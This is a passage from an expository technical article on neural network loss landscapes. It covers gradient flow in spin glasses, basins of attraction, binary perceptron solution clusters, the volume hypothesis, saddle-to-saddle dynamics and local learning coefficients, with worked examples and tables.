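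| Model | Threshold | Gradient flow | Algorithmic bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 3 only | −1.633 | −1.633 | −1.633 |
| 50% degree 2, 50% degree 9 | −1.846 | −1.842 | −1.913 |
| 90% degree 2, 10% degree 9 | −1.678 | −1.590 | −1.591 |

In the second model, gradient flow stops just above the threshold, although better algorithms can go well below it. In the third, the threshold is lower than any known fast algorithm can reach, and gradient flow is almost optimal. The size of the gap also depends on the degrees. Lang and colleagues find no gap for mixtures of degree 3 with another degree below 10. Their solution assumes that the flow stops at the first stable state it reaches. Numerical tests on two mixtures were consistent with this but converged very slowly.

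*Tight Lipschitz Hardness for Optimizing Mean Field Spin Glasses* (Huang and Sellke, 2021) proved the algorithmic bound without counting critical points. The bound depends only on how strongly the losses at two points are correlated. The proof covers mixtures of even degrees and stable algorithms, whose output changes little when the random coefficients change slightly. Gradient flow over a bounded time is one such algorithm. Researchers conjecture that the bound also holds for other mixtures.

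Counts of marginal minima can still bound the loss at which an algorithm ends. Kent-Dobias (2024), in *Algorithm-independent bounds on complex optimization through the statistics of marginal optima*, calculated the range of losses at which marginal minima exist and compared it with results for gradient descent and message passing. Both algorithms ended within the range, though often far from its limits. The loss at which most marginal minima lie also seemed to be an upper limit on the final loss of gradient descent, but Kent-Dobias found no theoretical reason for this.

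## Do counts tell which solution training reaches?

A list of minima does not show how likely training is to end at each one. Plain gradient descent always ends at the same place if it starts from the same weights, so the outcome is random only because the starting weights are. The starting points that lead to a minimum form its basin of attraction, and the probability of reaching the minimum is the probability that the starting weights lie in this basin. That probability matches the minimum's share of the count only if all basins are equally likely.

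A loss with one weight shows the difference:

L(w) = 3w⁴ − 2w³ − 6w² + 6w + 7.

The loss has slope 12(w + 1)(w − ½)(w − 1). It has a global minimum at −1, where the loss is 0, and a bad local minimum at 1, where the loss is 8. A local maximum at ½ separates them. With small steps, gradient descent goes to −1 from any start below ½ and to 1 from any start above it.

| Starting weight, uniform between | Step size | Ends at −1 | Ends at 1 |
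|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.01 | 75% | 25% |
| 0 and 1 | 0.01 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.1 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 100% | 0% |
| −1 and 1 | 0.1 | 0% | 100% |

Every row has two minima, and the last row differs from the first only in the step size α. Descent can settle at a minimum only if the curvature there is below 2/α, which is 20 for α = 0.1. The curvature is 36 at the global minimum, −1, and 12 at the bad minimum, 1. Runs therefore jump around near the global minimum until they land above ½, and then they settle at the bad one.

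Safran and Shamir's ReLU networks with six neurons had at least six bad minima for every global one, yet only 0.3% of runs ended at a bad minimum. In other networks, some runs get stuck in flat channels and don't reach a minimum.

### Rare solutions that algorithms find

The binary perceptron is a single neuron whose n weights are each 1 or −1. Its output is the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs, and the task is to match randomly chosen outputs for m random input patterns. The weights are discrete, so there is no gradient, but weights that fit every pattern correspond to global minima. For large n, such solutions exist when m/n is below about 0.833.

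Almost all solutions of the binary perceptron are isolated. Gong and Li proved in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (2026) that for any fixed ratio m/n, all but a vanishing fraction of the solutions have no other solution within distance δn. The distance between two solutions is the number of weights on which they differ, and δ is a positive constant that depends on the ratio.

The reason is that every pattern involves every weight. The weighted sums are spread over a range of about √n, so about √n of the patterns have a sum very close to zero. Changing one weight moves every sum by a fixed amount, which can push any of these patterns onto the wrong side. The chance that they all stay on the correct side is about e^(−c√n) for some constant c, and there are only n weights to try, so it is unlikely that changing any single weight gives another solution. The chance that changing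 a given set of k weights gives another solution is at most about e^(−c√(nk)). If k is a small enough fraction of n, this chance remains small even when multiplied by the number of ways to choose the k weights.

Several simple algorithms solve the problem for ratios up to between 0.69 and 0.75, in a time that grows almost in proportion to its size, even though an algorithm that makes local changes would seem unlikely to find an isolated point among 2ⁿ. Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015), in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, found that these algorithms reach a rare kind of solution, from which a random walk that changes one weight at a time can travel a distance proportional to n without leaving the set of solutions.

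An ordinary count misses these solutions because isolated ones vastly outnumber them. Baldassi and colleagues therefore gave more weight to solutions with more neighbours. Using the replica method, they calculated that dense regions of solutions exist at every ratio below 0.833. They also studied a version in which another perceptron, the teacher, provides the desired outputs. Solutions in the dense regions predicted the teacher's outputs on new inputs better than typical solutions did, although the teacher is an isolated solution. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) reports the same qualitative results for weights with more than two possible values.

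*Binary perceptron* (Abbe, Li and Sly, 2021) proves part of this for small ratios m/n. Its algorithm first sets most of the weights arbitrarily. It then sets the next block of weights by a vote among the patterns that are furthest from being satisfied, and repeats this with fewer patterns and smaller blocks. The algorithm takes on the order of n² steps. With high probability, the solution it finds belongs to a connected cluster that stretches across almost the whole space, so one can change nearly every weight, one at a time, and have a solution at each step.

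Gong and Li combined their theorem with an earlier result to show that, in this model with Gaussian inputs, any algorithm that is stable in the sense used for spin glasses and succeeds with high probability almost never finds the most common kind of solution.

### Sampling networks at random

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) compared typical solutions with trained ones in larger networks. Its "guess-and-check" method draws all the weights at random until a draw fits every training example. With few training examples, this and other gradient-free methods reached test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues concluded that good generalization does not depend strongly on the optimizer.

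This supports the volume hypothesis, which holds that most of the weights that fit the training data, measured by volume, also do well on new data. The volume of a low-loss region is closer to a probability than a count is, but it differs from the size of the region's basin. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) draw this distinction in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, since the basin also includes all the high-loss weights that flow into the region.

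Later experiments gave conflicting results. In 2024, Peleg and Hein repeated guess-and-check with up to 32 training examples and two classes, and got worse test accuracy than with gradient descent. They attributed the earlier result to the choice of initialization and how the loss was normalized. Yang and colleagues used methods from molecular dynamics on larger data sets and found that typical low-loss networks often did as well as trained ones, or better.

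Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggested that the size of the data set explains the disagreement. They studied image classifiers with binary weights, for which guess-and-check would take far too long. Instead they used a random walk that becomes less likely to return to a combination of training and test accuracy the more often it has been there. The penalty needed to even out the visits gives the relative number of networks with each combination. The table compares the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training images with the accuracy after gradient descent, for a network with about 76,000 weights:

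| Training images | MNIST, typical | MNIST, trained | Fashion-MNIST, typical | Fashion-MNIST, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30 for all three architectures on both data sets. I don't think this settles the dispute, though, and "gap" can be defined in more than one way.

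If we compare errors instead, the typical MNIST network made 1.7 times as many as the trained one with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

Architecture also affects how well guess-and-check generalizes. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for products of matrices, guess-and-check generalizes worse as the matrices get wider and better as their number increases.

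### Attraction to singular points

The ED degree leaves out singular points, but training may favour some of them. Take the curve (t², t³), which has a cusp at t = 0. For a target (u, v), the loss near the cusp is

(t² − u)² + (t³ − v)² ≈ u² + v² − 2ut².

The cusp is critical for every target, and it is a local minimum for targets in the half-plane where u is negative. An ordinary point of the curve is critical only for targets on one line. A point where a curve crosses itself is critical only for targets on two lines, one for each branch.

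Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025), in *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, found the same contrast between two kinds of polynomial network. They call a set of weights critically exposed if it contains a critical point for a set of targets with positive volume. For a fully connected network whose activation function is zero at zero, they proved that subnetworks, in which some hidden neurons have only zero weights, are critically exposed. The weights of these neurons do not affect the loss to first order, so any critical point of the smaller network is also a critical point of the larger one, and the smaller network has critical points for a large set of targets.

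A convolutional network uses each filter weight at many positions, so one cannot switch off a single neuron this way. If the activation function is a generic polynomial of high enough degree with no constant term, every singular point except the zero function is a self-crossing. Shahverdi and colleagues proved that no lower-dimensional set of weights is critically exposed if it avoids the zero function. They point to an experiment in which convolutional networks that started with almost all their weights at zero recovered and learned well.

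These theorems do not establish whether the exposed points are minima. With one hidden layer, they are usually saddles, for the same reason as in linear networks. Noise can still keep training near such a saddle. Suppose that, close to zero, one training example multiplies an idle neuron's weights by 1.5 and another multiplies them by 0.6. The average factor is 1.05, so descent on the whole data set moves the weights away from zero. But training on the examples one at a time multiplies the weights by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 per pass, so after 50 passes they are about 200 times smaller. Feng Chen and colleagues described this kind of attraction to subnetworks in 2023.

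*Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) studies where the map from weights to functions loses rank, meaning that small changes to the weights can move the function in fewer independent directions than usual. It proves that for fully connected networks that raise each weighted sum to a high enough power, this happens exactly at subnetworks, a term that here includes networks with duplicate neurons. If no layer after the input has more than ten neurons, the proof requires a power above 810 with one hidden layer and above about 6.6 million with three.

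Marchetti and colleagues note that when data are scarce and no real function fits them exactly, any global minimum on the smooth part of the function space must lie on the ramification locus. The training inputs determine the locus, and the desired outputs determine where on it the minimum is. This does not show that descent reaches the global minimum, and if exact fits exist, it gives no way to choose between them. On the sphere with the target (0.3, 0.5), for example, descent ends at whichever of the two zero-loss points is in the hemisphere where it started.

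### One saddle after another

Saddles can affect the result even if training does not end at one. Consider a linear network with one hidden layer and the loss ‖W − T‖², where W is the product of its two weight matrices. Suppose that W starts with the same singular vectors as the target T, that all its singular values equal a tiny number ε, and that the two layers are balanced. In the limit of small steps, the singular value p that must grow to s then follows

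dp/dt = 4p(s − p).

It reaches half its final size after about ln(s/ε)/(4s) units of time, so larger singular values come first. For T = diag(3, 2, 1) and ε = 10⁻⁶, the loss starts at 14 and falls in three steps:

| Singular value | Time to reach half | Loss once learned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.24 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 0 |

Saxe and colleagues derived this order of learning in 2013. On the way to T, descent passes close to the saddles at 0, diag(3, 0, 0) and diag(3, 2, 0), so such training is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. If the hidden layer has at least three neurons, the network has eight critical functions, and descent comes close to only four of them. With m singular values, it would come close to m + 1 of the 2^m critical functions. The other critical functions don't affect the path, but the saddles it passes can determine the result if training stops early. At time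 2.5, for instance, the network computes almost exactly the best rank-2 approximation of T.

The plateaus last longer in deeper networks. In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², both weights take 4.1 units of time to grow from 0.01 to 0.5. In the three-weight network with loss ½(xyz − 1)², all three weights take 98 units, because the saddle at the origin is non-strict.

Nonlinear networks show a similar progression from simple to complex functions. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments by Kalimeris and colleagues in which a linear classifier could explain most of what a network had learned early in training. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) examines how training escapes the first saddle and the bias towards low-rank weight matrices there. However, the exact solution for linear networks relies on singular values that grow independently,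 and nonlinear networks generally have no such decomposition.

### How degenerate is a solution?

A count gives a sharp minimum and a very flat one the same weight. The local learning coefficient, from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, measures the difference. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε tends to zero, V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor, and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A nondegenerate minimum with d weights has λ = d/2, and degenerate minima have smaller values:

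| Loss near the minimum | λ |
|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1 |
| x² + y⁴ | 3/4 |
| (ab − 1)² | 1/2 |

In Bayesian statistics, if solutions fit equally well, the probability of the region around each one falls like N^(−λ) as the number of examples N grows. With 10,000 examples, a region whose λ is lower by ¼ is about ten times as probable, apart from constant factors.

Kohn and colleagues relate λ to the rank of the derivative of the map from weights to functions. If the loss is exactly quadratic near the solution, λ is half this rank, so it is lower at subnetworks. But the quadratic approximation can fail at subnetworks. For example, if the two-weight network must learn the zero function, its loss is a²b². The rank at the origin is 0, so half the rank is also 0, but λ is ½.

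Computing λ exactly is difficult, so researchers usually estimate it by sampling weights near the solution, with no guarantee that the sampling has converged. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives the first algorithm that computes λ exactly for every polynomial in two variables. The algorithm plots the exponents of each term as a point, then finds the smallest convex region that contains these points and everything above and to the right of them. In suitable coordinates, if the diagonal meets the region's boundary at (δ, δ), then λ = 1/δ. For x² + y⁴, the boundary includes the segment from (2, 0) to (0, 4), which the diagonal meets at (4/3, 4/3), so λ is ¾. For (y − x)², the same rule would give 1, but the correct value is ½. The algorithm detects such cases and changes variables,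 here by replacing y − x with a single variable.

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues applied the algorithm to small polynomial networks that reuse the same two weights in every layer, and found that λ can fall as layers are added. The same happens in an even smaller network, where h layers all multiply by the same weight w. If the target is zero, the loss is w^(2h) and λ is 1/(2h), which falls as h grows.

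A low coefficient λ means that many weights near a solution fit almost as well, but it does not determine how often gradient descent reaches that solution. The one-weight loss with minima at −1 and 1 has λ = ½ at both, yet anywhere from none to all of the runs end at −1, depending on where they start and on the step size.
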